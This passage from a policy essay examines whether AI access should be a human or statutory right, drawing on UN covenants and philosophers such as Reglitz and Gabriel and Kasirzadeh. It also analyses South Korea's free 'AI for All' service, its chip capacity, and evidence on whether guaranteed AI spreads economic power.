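Supporters of markets can reply that four companies are not a monopoly and that others are building too. The largest known AI data centre belongs to SpaceXAI, which is not one of the four. Developers can also follow the leaders without matching their spending, for instance by training on the outputs of stronger models. Zuckerberg wants US policy to protect this practice, although the developers of the stronger models object.

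The price war could itself reduce the number of suppliers. Fortune (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley regards up to $300 billion of bonds as vulnerable if token prices don't keep up. The bonds finance smaller cloud companies that borrowed to build data centres before they had tenants. If these companies fail, new owners who buy their data centres cheaply can charge less. But if the buyers are the four largest companies, compute will become more concentrated.

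### Cheap AI without ownership

Lower prices don't necessarily mean less money for the owners of AI. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that the average price per token on Vercel's service fell 13.6% in July 2026 while spending grew 37%, which implies that customers used about 59% more tokens. Defenders of markets see nothing wrong with this, because customers presumably bought the extra tokens only when they expected them to be worth the price.

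Competition policy doesn't change who owns the companies. If a court made Google spin off its cloud business, Google's shareholders would normally receive the shares in the new company. The industry would have one more competitor, but the richest tenth of households would own as much of it as before.

The best reply is that people can gain from AI as customers without owning any of it. In the earlier example, competition led the insurer to pass the $54 it saved on each claim to its policyholders. If markets worked this well everywhere, AI companies would earn modest profits, and a public fund would have much less to share out.

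Whether a household comes out ahead then depends on what happens to its pay. A household that earns and spends $50,000 a year, with 40% going to things whose price AI cuts in half, saves $10,000 a year. If its pay falls by more than that, it is worse off. Cheap AI also won't lower its rent if most of that rent pays for land.

Zuckerberg expects jobs to remain plentiful, partly because compute will always be finite. If people can use it to invent valuable new things, he argues, it will make little sense to spend it on automating existing jobs. This reasoning is sound while the compute needed to do those jobs stays expensive. A clerk keeps her job if the chips that could replace her would be more profitable in other uses. But the market case also relies on the price of a given capability falling by a factor of five to ten every year. Both conditions can hold for a time if demand for inventions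 grows even faster. Otherwise, falling prices will make the clerk easier to replace, even though she benefits from them as a customer.

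## Whether access to AI can be a human right

Competition may make AI cheap enough for almost everyone, but it doesn't entitle anyone to access. Some supporters of guaranteed access therefore want a human right to AI, which would not depend on what companies choose to offer or what a legislature is willing to fund.

### Human, constitutional and statutory rights

A human right is a claim that every person has, regardless of their country's laws. In *The Human Right to Free Internet Access*, Reglitz (2020) holds that a human right must protect something essential to a minimally decent life and must matter enough that other countries should step in if a government can't or won't secure it.

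A constitutional right binds one country's government, and the legislature can't repeal it by an ordinary vote. "Civil right" is a looser term for a right that people have under their own country's law. A statutory entitlement, such as a pension, comes from an ordinary law, so the next legislature can cut it.

Advocates of access to AI use the word "right" for several kinds of claim. In the Manila Bulletin column, Anna Mae Yu Lamentillo asks for a new human right to "capable, safe AI". Help Net Security's *Should AI access be treated as a civil right across generations?* describes a position paper that calls for a civil right instead, arguing that shortages of energy, network capacity and compute will otherwise reduce people's access. Frazier wants Congress to create a statutory entitlement. Montana's Right to Compute Act is also a statute, but it only restrains the government. Lehane speaks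 of treating access as a right without naming a law that would create it. Bordoloi (2026), in *South Korea Made Generative AI a Citizen's Right*, applies the word to a national programme.

A human right to AI may be less useful to people than a statute that guarantees a specific amount. If Congress entitled Maria to $10 of AI tokens a month and the tokens didn't arrive, she could sue under the statute. A human right to an unspecified amount of AI would be much harder for her to enforce.

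### The argument and its legal texts

The argument for a human right has four steps:

1. Everyone has rights to education, work, information and a share in the benefits of science.
2. If people can't enjoy one of these rights without a certain technology, they have a claim to that technology too.
3. AI is such a technology, or soon will be.
4. Somebody therefore has a duty to provide it.

Most governments have already accepted a right to benefit from science, which is the first step towards a right to AI access. Article 27 of the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits" (Utrecht University's *Article 27* reproduces the text). The Declaration is not a treaty, but the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) is, and its article 15 recognises everyone's right "to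 enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". A state must work towards this "to the maximum of its available resources", though it doesn't have to achieve it at once.

Both articles also protect the "moral and material interests" of authors, including authors of scientific work. A right to share in AI therefore wouldn't cancel its developers' claim to a return.

The most detailed official interpretation is the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020). The committee, a panel of experts that monitors the Covenant, wants states to ensure equal access to the applications of science, particularly those that people need to enjoy other rights. It says states have a core obligation, which they must meet as a priority, to ensure access to applications that are "critical" to health and other economic, social and cultural rights. This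 is very close to the second step of the argument. If AI became critical to education, a lawyer could claim access to it under article 15 without needing a new right.

The committee didn't take that step. On AI, it mentions gains in productivity but also unemployment and discrimination, and asks states to regulate companies and the control of data. It wrote this before chatbots became widely used, so its silence about providing AI to everyone is weak evidence either way.

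Other parts of the comment would affect the design of an entitlement. The committee interprets the right as covering the most advanced and up-to-date science that is generally accepted, which is hard to reconcile with Lehane's exclusion of unmediated access to frontier systems. States may limit the right, but they must choose the least restrictive limit that works. A government that wanted to deny the public a model that can find security holes would have to explain why safeguards on the model weren't enough. The comment also includes a strong presumption against taking back what a state has already provided, which would help people whose government later tried to cut their token allowance.

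These provisions depend on governments' willingness to follow them. *Innovating in uncharted terrain* (Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann) points out that the comment is non-binding. A more serious gap is that the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, signed the Covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, so it has no obligation under article 15.

### Whether people need AI to enjoy their rights

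The third step is the hardest to establish. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from transformative technologies. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, which would probably have to meet some of those claims. Although both are sympathetic to the conclusion, they concede that AI may not currently be necessary for human rights in many of its standard uses. They can imagine exceptions, such as predicting extreme weather.

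Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply by loosening the test. They argue that a technology doesn't have to be the only way of securing a right if it is the best feasible way. For example, if a government could hire a chemistry teacher for a district that has none but isn't going to, an AI tutor may be the best that a student there can get. They compare this with mobile phones in poor countries, which have helped people to earn a living, learn and get help in emergencies without waiting for better institutions.

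They also argue that rights entitle people to more as technology improves. Adequate health care now includes treatments that nobody could have demanded in 1948. If AI makes a higher standard of health or education easy to reach, people may gain a claim to that standard.

The looser test makes the argument more plausible, but it also makes the claim to AI depend on the alternatives. If the ministry finds a teacher and the students learn more from her than from the tutor, they no longer have a human-rights claim to the tutor. There is also a risk that a ministry that could afford the teacher will offer the tutor instead and announce that it has met its obligations.

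People can also need AI simply because others have it. *A Constitutional Right* compares this to an auditorium full of shouting citizens where only a few have bullhorns. Maria is in that position when her landlord's lawyer uses AI against her. But her disadvantage doesn't show that everyone should have AI, because a housing court could instead limit how landlords use it. The US Supreme Court has similarly let authorities restrict sound amplifiers.

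### Who has to provide it, and how much

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider three difficulties with basing a claim to technology on human rights. One is that the argument might cover vaccines but not most other inventions. They reply that the argument is strongest for general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which affect almost every part of life. That would include AI if it becomes as important as they expect.

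The next difficulty is deciding who has the duty to provide the technology. On one view, the duty belongs first to a person's own state. If that state fails, the duty passes to others until it reaches whoever is best able to help, which could be a rich country or an AI company. On the rival view, everyone has human rights duties from the start, but each person or company has some discretion over how to fulfil them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that on either view AI developers should do their fair share, and sometimes more if others do nothing.

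Discretion makes the right hard to claim. OpenAI could answer that it already serves hundreds of millions of people for free, and Maria could not show that it owed her in particular a sixth exchange with its chatbot. For her to have such a claim, a state has to turn the moral duty into a law that specifies an amount, which gives her a statutory entitlement.

When high prices keep people from essential medicines, the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recommends a more forceful method. It says governments should, if necessary, use compulsory licences, which let other manufacturers make a patented product. This would be harder with a closed AI model, because the developer keeps the model's parameters secret, whereas a patent discloses how an invention works. A government would have to force the company to hand over the parameters.

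The remaining difficulty is that a human right to technology lasts only while a person's basic needs are unmet, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept. This may be the right's most important limit as a response to economic centralisation. A government could fully satisfy the right by giving everyone enough AI to learn, find work and deal with officials, while a few shareholders still received most of the country's income.

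### Arguments without a ceiling

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore add four arguments that would still apply in a world where everyone's basic needs were met.

The simplest argument for sharing AI is beneficence, the principle that someone who can do a great deal of good while sacrificing little ought to do it. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while women and babies died in difficult births. Building frontier AI costs far more than making forceps, so a developer could say that sharing it isn't a small sacrifice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost is small relative to the potential benefit. Philosophers who think morality can demand only so much of anyone, however much good it would do, won't accept that answer.

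They also appeal to the luck of where people are born. A child in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as one in a rich country, and has done nothing to deserve it. Sharing technology is one way to reduce that unfairness. To critics who ask why rich countries shouldn't just send money, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that these countries are not sending enough, and that technology has an unusually large effect on a country's prospects.

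Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's third additional argument resembles Sanders's claim that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, but extends beyond the United States. They argue that developers rely on centuries of science, on publicly funded universities and on miners, teachers and transport workers around the world, and owe all these contributors something in return. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected that people don't have to pay for benefits that others confer on them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies actively gather public knowledge on an industrial scale to make something they can sell, rather than passively receiving it. It is less clear what a subsistence farmer has contributed to a language model. Their practical answer is that nobody can separate out each person's contribution, so the best way to repay people is to include everyone.

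Finally, they argue that a world economy with coercive rules has to be fair to the people who live under it. They think it isn't now, partly because trade rules often protect industries in rich countries at the expense of poorer ones. Companies that profit from those rules share responsibility for fixing this, and spreading the benefits of AI would be one way to do it.

These arguments go further than human rights do, but they support a share in AI's *benefits*, which need not mean access to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that redistributing the financial returns could satisfy this claim, as could an ordinary market with low enough prices. Somebody who accepted all four arguments could vote for a global dividend and against a token programme. Only the human-rights argument specifically supports access, and it depends on a need for AI that its own defenders say may not exist yet in most cases.

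### Internet access as a test case

Philosophers and engineers have already argued over whether internet access is a human right. The best-known denial came from Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet and was then a vice president at Google. Cerf (2012) wrote in *Internet Access Is Not a Human Right* that "technology is an enabler of rights, not a right itself". He gave the example of a horse, which people once needed to make a living. The living was what mattered, and a right to a horse would be useless to most people today. He later told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Vint Cerf of Google on Internet rights*, that the internet was one of many technologies for human interaction, like the book and the phone, and that something better might follow.

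Cerf was more open to a civil right. The United States never declared a right to a telephone, but it came close with its policy of universal service, which aims to make telephone lines available even in remote areas.

Reglitz accepts that the internet matters only as a means, but argues that access to it can still be a human right. He counts literacy, which is also a means, as a human right because nothing else can replace it, and he thinks the same is now true of the internet. In 2002, the food company Nestlé demanded $6 million from Ethiopia over a business that an earlier government had nationalised. After thousands of people emailed to protest, it accepted $1.5 million and invested the money in charitable projects there. People without internet access can't easily take part in such campaigns. *Internet Access and Socio-economic Human Rights* (Reglitz, 2024) later extended the argument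 beyond politics, calling the internet "practically indispensable" for education, health care, housing and finding work.

The comparison with literacy works better for the internet than for AI. The internet connects people to everyone else who uses it, which no number of libraries or town squares can do. A lawyer, an accountant or a translator could do much of what a chatbot does for Maria. She needs AI because she can't afford them, so her case is more like legal aid than literacy.

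Cerf's objection is strongest against a right that names a particular product. Article 15 avoids this, because the "applications" of science can include a telephone in one decade and an AI model in another. A separate right would still have a practical advantage, because AI can help with education, health and legal disputes, and if each ministry considered only its own area, perhaps none would see enough reason to pay for general access.

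The UN has not recognised a separate human right to internet access, although Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that it has. In 2016 the UN adopted a non-binding resolution on protecting people's existing rights online. Some countries have gone further, and their experience suggests what legal recognition can achieve.

Cerf mentions France, where parliament passed a law in 2009 that let an agency cut off internet access for people who repeatedly downloaded pirated music and films. The Constitutional Council struck down that power, ruling that freedom of expression now included the freedom to go online and that only a court could restrict it. The ruling protected people from losing a connection they already had, but it didn't help households that couldn't afford one.

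Finland did more for people without a connection, through ordinary telecommunications rules. From July 2010, designated companies had to offer every permanent home a connection of at least one megabit per second at a reasonable price, and Finland has since raised the minimum speed. Most Finns were already online, so the obligation mainly mattered in places that companies had found unprofitable. An AI entitlement could also set a minimum that rises over time, though no measure of AI quality is as simple as megabits per second.

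### Whether a human right to AI is affordable

The philosopher James Nickel, whose account of human rights Reglitz draws on, holds that something can be a human right only if most countries can afford it today. Reglitz adds that one person's interest has to justify only her own share of the cost, not the cost of the whole system.

Giving $10 of AI a month to eight billion people would cost $960 billion a year, which is less than 1% of world output. But in a country with an average income of $1,000 a year, $120 per person would be 12% of national income, more than its government could pay. If the price of the same AI fell by 80% each year, a year's access would cost $4.80 per person after two years, or about 0.5% of income. The right might then be affordable almost everywhere.

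By that time, most people in richer countries could easily buy the same AI. A human right to AI would mainly matter to the very poor and to people whom a government or company wanted to exclude. Human rights exist largely to protect such people, but a right that matters mainly to them is only a modest answer to economic centralisation.

A right to AI would also have to cover what people need in order to use it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that two billion people have no internet access. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) asked whether a right to the internet would imply a right to the electricity it needs, and a right to AI raises the same question about electricity, a device and a connection. For a family with none of these, each would cost more than the AI tokens.

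### How a privilege becomes a right

According to *Access to Generative AI* (Reslan, Malfacini and Chen, 2026), earlier technologies tended to start as expensive privileges, then get cheaper and spread, and access began to look like a right once people without it couldn't take a meaningful part in society.

On this account, access to a technology can become a right even if the technology doesn't improve. A bank that closes its last branch makes the internet necessary for its customers, even if its website is no better. Governments and companies could make AI necessary in the same way, by using it to replace the staff who answer questions. They can therefore choose between giving everyone access to AI and keeping enough staff that people can manage without it.

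Timing is also a problem. While AI is rare, people can live without it, so access isn't yet a right. By the time people need AI, most of them already have it, and those who don't may have spent years at a disadvantage. Lamentillo and Frazier want governments to act earlier, which means relying on a forecast that people will come to need it.

Many people also worry that adding new human rights weakens the old ones. Cerf feared that elevating a particular technology would lead people to value the wrong things. Reglitz, who defends a new right, agrees that the list must be minimal, because more states will fail to meet higher standards. If nearly every government violates some human right, accusing a government of violating one loses much of its force.

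Some evidence suggests that declaring a right isn't enough to make governments take it seriously. More than half a century after the Covenant, the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights found that science was among the subjects that states gave the least attention in their reports. The UN declared a right to development in 1986. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) describes that right as more contested than the cultural rights in article 15, despite strong support in poorer countries. However, neither case shows that a neglected right harms other rights.

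Competition for money is a more direct threat. A state that has to use its available resources to the maximum can fund a new obligation only by raising more money or spending less on something else. If a ministry buys AI tutors with money meant for teachers, the right to AI has weakened the right to education, unless the tutors teach at least as well. Deriving the right to AI from older rights, as Reglitz does for internet access, offers some protection, because the ministry would then have to show that the tutors improved education.

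### A right to shape AI

Mushkani and colleagues also call for a "Right to AI", but they mean something very different from Lehane. They want individuals and communities to help decide what AI systems are for, what data they use and which risks are acceptable. They model this on the "right to the city", the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's idea that residents should shape their city rather than leave it to planners and property developers.

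Mushkani and colleagues rank arrangements for AI by how much say the public has. At the lowest level, which they call a "minimal" right to AI, people use AI services and perhaps fill in a feedback form. Higher up, companies take some account of users' views, and above that, government agencies set the rules. Mushkani and colleagues ultimately want citizens to share power through local AI councils, public audits and cooperatively managed data.

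The four access schemes that Lehane, Altman, Frazier, and Drago and Laine proposed would leave most people near the bottom of this ranking. Frazier's tokens would let Maria choose between models but give her no say in whether landlords may use AI to draft eviction notices. If she sat on a local council, she could propose a rule about that, which might help her more than the tokens.

This version of the right also has some support in the Covenant. The committee interprets article 15 as including a right to take part in scientific progress "and in decisions concerning its direction". The French, Spanish and Russian texts of the Universal Declaration support this interpretation, because they refer to participating in scientific advancement where the English refers to sharing in it.

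But participation takes time, and people with two jobs have little of it. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that companies can invite the public to meetings and then ignore what they hear. A council with real power could also vote to keep out AI that a minority badly needs. When the public participated in AI decisions through the November ballots on data centres, voters mostly chose restrictions. A right to receive AI would protect an individual against such a majority, so it can conflict with the right to participate.

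### A right to refuse AI

The Manila Bulletin column pairs access with a right to opt out and reach a human being, especially in health, finance and justice. The committee generally leaves adults to choose whether to use what a right offers. It wants states to guarantee that people can refuse medical treatment once they know the risks and benefits, and that farmers can choose which technologies suit them. Not every right includes a right to refuse, since the Covenant makes primary education for children both free and compulsory.

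Refusing AI can mean several things. Maria can decline to use her tokens, which burdens nobody. She can ask that a person rather than a model decide her insurance claim, which requires the insurer to employ someone. She can't reasonably demand that her competitors stop using AI so that she can do without it, although she may lose customers to them if they keep using it.

Letting people choose a human decision-maker is affordable as long as few do. Suppose a benefits office handles 100,000 claims a year, and each claim costs $1 to decide by AI or $30 by a clerk. The office would spend $100,000 a year using only AI and $3 million using only clerks. If 2% of claimants choose a clerk, it spends $158,000. If 40% do, it spends $1.26 million and will be tempted to make them wait. A right to reach a human therefore needs a limit on waiting times, or the office can undermine the right through delay.

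The best reason to pair the two rights is that guaranteed access can turn into an obligation to use AI. Once every citizen has an AI allowance, an official can close the service counter and tell people to have their AI fill in the form. Somebody who distrusts the model, or doesn't want to give it her medical history, is then worse off than before she had the allowance.

But a right to refuse also weakens the argument for access. If every office, clinic and bank has to offer a human alternative that works equally well, nobody strictly needs AI to deal with them. A supporter of both rights would have to rely on the looser test, that AI is the best feasible help for many people, or on uses where no institution has a human to offer, such as Maria's bookkeeping.

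## Whether a guaranteed minimum of AI spreads economic power

The South Korean government plans to launch "AI for All", a free AI service for anyone in the country, on 15 December 2026. Small businesses may be able to use it for help with tasks such as accounting. Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, defended the idea in July by comparing it with welfare payments. "If cash helps people consume, computing helps them produce," he wrote (Bahk, 2026, *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*).

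AI can help people produce more without giving them more economic power, because their rivals may gain even more from it. A free minimum of AI spreads economic power only if it gives ordinary people a larger share of income or more control over how they earn it.

### South Korea's "AI for All"

Kim wrote that access to AI "should now be regarded as a basic right". His post created no legal right, but the science ministry attached conditions to its support for the companies running the service. Bahk reports that they must keep essential functions free even after they use up the computing that the government gives them. These are the functions of a general chatbot and of an agent that finds public services, checks whether people qualify and applies on their behalf. The companies may not cap their use, but they can charge for specialised features or run advertising, according to 안 (2026), in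 *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*.

The ministry chose three groups of companies from six applicants to provide the free AI service (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). The telecoms operators SK Telecom and KT lead one group each, and Kakao, which owns the messaging app KakaoTalk, leads the third. The groups share 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips this year, and from 2027 the state will also pay part of their costs. After that, the ministry wants to develop the service into a personal assistant for every citizen that can help with money, study and retirement planning.

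The programme is also meant to build up the country's AI industry. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, reports that at least half of the models in each service must be Korean, and at least 30% of model use must go to Korean models from other companies. The operators may use foreign models only for work that Korean ones can't do well, such as difficult reasoning.

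The companies were making their final checks on 2 December (The Korea Herald, *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15*, 2026). So far only people involved in the service have tried it, and the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, doesn't expect it to be finished until the end of 2027 (송, *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*, 2026). Nobody can yet measure its effect on earnings, so any judgement has to rest on its design and on evidence from elsewhere.

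Bae has said that the technology will be almost 90% as good as some foreign companies' paid services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). The effect of that gap depends on the task. Suppose a foreign model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and a Korean model is 90% as reliable, getting each step right about 89% of the time. The difference is modest for a single question, but an agent that has to get 20 steps right in a row would succeed 82% of the time with the foreign model and 10% with the Korean one. An agent that can correct its mistakes would do better, but small differences in reliability still matter more for agents than for chatbots.

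Most other national schemes are narrower. Estonia's AI Leap, which began in September 2025, gives AI tools only to upper secondary students and their teachers.

### How much AI the chips can supply

In July, Nam estimated how many people 256 B200s could serve, which was the allocation then planned for each of two operators. Nvidia's tests suggest that one chip can produce about 10,000 tokens a second with a medium-sized model, so 256 chips can produce 2.56 million. Someone who asks four questions a day and gets answers of 500 tokens uses 2,000 tokens a day, or 0.023 a second on average. But people ask more questions at some hours than at others. If demand at the busiest time is six times the average, the operator needs 0.139 tokens a second for each user:

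2,560,000 ÷ 0.139 ≈ 18.4 million daily users.

On the same assumptions, all 512 chips could serve about 37 million people. Shared among South Korea's 51.7 million residents, their output would be about 1,400 tokens, or roughly a thousand English words, per person per day.

That is enough for a few questions about a tax form but very little for an agent, which may work for hours. The table is based on an agent writing 50 tokens a second, the speed Nam assumes for a chatbot's answers.

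| Use | Tokens produced | Equivalent in residents' daily shares |
|---|---|---|
| One chatbot answer | 500 | About a third of one |
| One agent writing for an hour | 180,000 | 126 |
| 1,000 agents writing for eight hours | 1.44 billion | About 1 million |

A company with 1,000 employees could therefore use as many tokens in a working day as a million residents receive. Running those agents would take only about five B200s at the speeds above, which a company that size could easily afford. The table leaves out everything agents have to read, so it understates the computing they need.

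The government plans to provide more in 2027. Its budget proposal set aside 250 billion won for the programme, enough to rent about 2,000 B200s and serve 10 million people a day, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, reports that parliament passed the budget on 2 December and kept the ministry's total for AI at 9.4 trillion won. The programme therefore probably kept its funding.

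Those figures imply 5,000 daily users per chip, while Nam's estimate implies 72,000, so the ministry is allowing about 14 times as much computing for each user. This looks prudent, because Nam's estimate assumes short questions and a model with 70 billion parameters, while SK Telecom's main model has 688 billion. A larger model usually needs more computing, though not always in proportion to its size, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token.

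The sum is still small, at about 4,800 won (roughly $3) per resident per year, or 25,000 won per expected daily user. An allocation of $10 a month, like the one costed earlier for Frazier's token floor, would come to $120 per person per year. The companies will add their own money, but a minimum on this scale is much closer to a good free chatbot than to the resources of a large firm.

### Who goes without AI now

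About 23 million South Koreans use generative AI, and 21 million of them use only the free versions of foreign services, according to 김 (2026), in *[모두의 AI] 전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는*. The government worries that daily limits on these versions leave free users further and further behind paying users. The new service would mainly benefit free users by letting them use AI for longer, if it is good enough for them to switch. Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI company 42Maru, said in August that Korean models were not yet good enough to compete with foreign ones.

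Another 29 million residents, including young children, don't use generative AI. Free versions already exist, so price can't be the main obstacle for most of them. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) distinguishes AI that is available from AI that people can actually use. Solaiman, who heads global policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, says practical access requires the money or computing power to run a model, an interface people can manage, and a model that is useful to them, for instance because it works in their language.

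South Korea's programme addresses the second of these. Nam (2026), in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*, reports that SK Telecom's group will offer agents by phone call and text message for people who struggle with apps, and that Kakao's service will work inside KakaoTalk without a new app. An elderly man who has never opened a chatbot may well be willing to phone one. Since these people start with no AI, reaching them could narrow the gap more than giving extra tokens to existing users.

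AI use also varies among companies. 김 reports that 49% of large firms use AI, compared with 29% of small and medium-sized ones, as do 40% of firms in the Seoul region, compared with 18% elsewhere. People in the industry whom 김 interviewed after the budget vote said that a free chatbot helps a shopkeeper but doesn't provide the specialists, data and investment that small manufacturers lack. The service also won't help people in Cambodia, where a Microsoft institute found that 5.7% of people use generative AI, compared with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates.

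### Whether AI helps weaker users catch up

If AI helps the least skilled most, equal access could narrow earnings gaps even though some people use it far more than others. The best-known evidence that less skilled workers benefit most comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2023), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents. When an AI system suggested replies during their chats with customers, the agents resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled workers resolved 34% more, while the most experienced hardly improved.

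Self-employed people may have a different experience. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average, it made no clear difference to their results. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained 15% or more, while those who had been struggling did somewhat worse than similar owners without the adviser.

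The two results are compatible. A support agent gets timely suggestions about problems the system has handled many times, and her employer has already defined her job. A business owner must decide what to ask and judge whether the advice suits her shop. A guaranteed minimum of AI puts people in the business owner's position. On this evidence, Maria could gain a good deal because she already runs a working taqueria, while somebody with a failing one might also need a human adviser. Both studies used models much weaker than today's, and better models may give struggling owners fewer bad ideas.

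AI can help novices catch up with better-paid colleagues without giving them more power over their employer. Suppose a veteran resolves three problems an hour and a novice two. If AI raises the novice's rate by 34% and leaves the veteran's unchanged, the veteran's lead shrinks from 50% to about 12%. The company then has less reason to pay extra for experience, so pay becomes more equal among workers. But unless novices can bargain for higher wages, much of the gain will go to the company or its customers.

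### Whether more output becomes more income

Kim's argument also assumes that people can sell what computing helps them produce. Research on programmers gives some reason to doubt this. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

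Programmers still have to test software, fix it and decide what to build, so as they write code faster, this other work soon limits how much they can release. Better agents may remove some of these delays, but they are less likely to remove the limit on demand, because people have limited time to try new apps. If developers release 30% more apps and total downloads stay the same, the average app gets 23% fewer downloads.

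Downloads are an imperfect measure of value. A program that a clinic writes for its own use may save it a great deal of money and never appear in an app store. Downloads also miss much of what people might do with free AI, such as filling in forms or learning chemistry. These gains are real, but they make life easier or cheaper without giving anyone a new source of income.

People who do compete for customers, like the freelance translator, may lose the gain from AI once everyone has the same help. If every restaurant in Laredo used AI to write better advertisements, the improvements might cancel each other out, and the gain would go to whoever sells the advertising space.

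### When both sides have AI

All three Korean groups promise to help small businesses analyse their sales and young people write job applications. Sales analysis could make a shop more productive without harming anyone else, but job applicants are mostly competing for a fixed number of places. If 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs and AI improves all their letters, 900 still won't get one. Some good candidates who write badly will overtake weaker candidates who write well, which is fairer, but applicants as a whole gain only if employers fill vacancies faster or choose better.

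*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) raises a concern about merit, arguing that people who can afford premium AI "borrow" abilities that others spent years acquiring. A free minimum would let poorer people do the same, but trained experts could still lose their advantage, and people with premium services would keep an advantage over those with only the minimum.

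Litigation shows how much depends on the other side's response. Suppose Maria's chance of winning her dispute equals her share of what the two sides spend on AI, and winning is worth $1,000 to her landlord. If she has m dollars' worth of AI, a landlord who wants the largest net gain will spend √(1,000 × m) − m, and

Maria's chance of winning = √(m ÷ 1,000).

Suppose a tenant with $10 of AI faces a landlord who spends $90, and she has a 10% chance of winning. If the government quadruples her allowance to $40, her chance would rise to 31% if he did nothing. But he raises his spending to $160, so it rises only to 20%. She still gains, but only about half as much as if he hadn't responded, and the two sides together now spend twice as much on AI. If the minimum is universal, the landlord also gets $40 of AI for free and pays for only the other $120.

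A landlord can't beat a tenant by spending more on AI if her lease gives her a complete defence. A guaranteed minimum of AI therefore does most to balance power where rules decide the result, and South Korea's public-service agents mostly handle matters of this kind. They may do more to equalise power than any other part of the programme, though the chatbot gets more attention.

### Energy and rationing

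A minimum large enough to help people in contests would need far more computing. If every South Korean had an agent that wrote for an hour a day, and demand still peaked at six times the average, this would take about 65,000 B200 chips on Nam's assumptions. The 2027 budget implies a price of 125 million won per chip, so the chips would cost around 8 trillion won a year, most of what the ministry will spend on AI. The true rental price may be lower, because the programme's 250 billion won also covers other costs.

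Agents have an advantage over chatbots because their users don't have to wait for them. If Maria's agent does her accounts overnight and everyone else's work is spread evenly over the day, about 11,000 chips would be enough, costing about 1.3 trillion won. A government could therefore afford a much larger minimum for work that can wait until morning than for work people want done at once.

Crowcroft and colleagues expect that, as shortages worsen, companies will restrict free access through higher prices, usage limits, terms that vary by country, or better service for institutions that can negotiate. They note that some universities already get faster connections to AI services than private users. The EU's AI Act places duties on the companies that supply AI but gives nobody a right to use it, so it would not prevent any of this.

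To show how demand could outgrow supply, Crowcroft and colleagues imagine 1.47 billion smartphone users, with each user's apps making 60 requests a second, or 88 billion requests a second in total. This is at best an upper limit, because they assume that every user reaches peak demand at the same moment. Sixty requests a second is also hard to reconcile with Nam's four questions a day. Since they wrote, free access has widened and the price of a given capability has kept falling. Their forecast is more plausible for agents, whose use of tokens could grow faster than prices fall.

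Energy is not a serious obstacle to providing a basic chatbot. If each B200 draws about two kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 2,000 of them need four megawatts, a small fraction of what one large data centre uses. The 65,000 chips for personal agents would need about 130 megawatts, which is a substantial load but one a rich country could supply.

Crowcroft and colleagues propose an "intergenerational" right that would guarantee people access to AI now and limit its total energy use, so that today's users don't leave later generations with a damaged environment. Because the limit would make it necessary to share out the available AI, they suggest borrowing fairness rules that engineers use for networks.

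Max-min fairness is one way to divide limited capacity, and it serves the smallest requests first. If a service can produce 12 units and three people want 2, 4 and 10, they get 2, 4 and 6. Cutting every request by the same percentage would give them 1.5, 3 and 7.5. If the person who wants 10 is the richest, an auction might give her all 10. A weighted rule could give more to some people, such as those with a disability.

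Max-min fairness suits a guaranteed minimum well, because ordinary users get everything they ask for and only the heaviest users have to wait. But it applies only to capacity inside the scheme, so it doesn't limit a bank that can rent chips elsewhere. A cap on all AI use would limit the bank, but it would also stop some valuable work and require the government to monitor private data centres.

Crowcroft and colleagues also propose splitting AI work so that simple steps run on a phone or a nearby computer and only the hardest reasoning runs in large data centres. They expect this to save energy and make people less dependent on a few suppliers. It could do both for easy tasks, but the hardest reasoning, where a large firm's advantage is likely to be greatest, would still run in someone else's data centre.

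### Dangerous capabilities

A government that promises AI to everyone can't choose its users. If one person in a million wants to cause serious harm, a service with 10 million daily users has about ten such users. The operators have to make every model in the service safe enough for those ten to use, so a universal minimum is unlikely to include the strongest models without restrictions.

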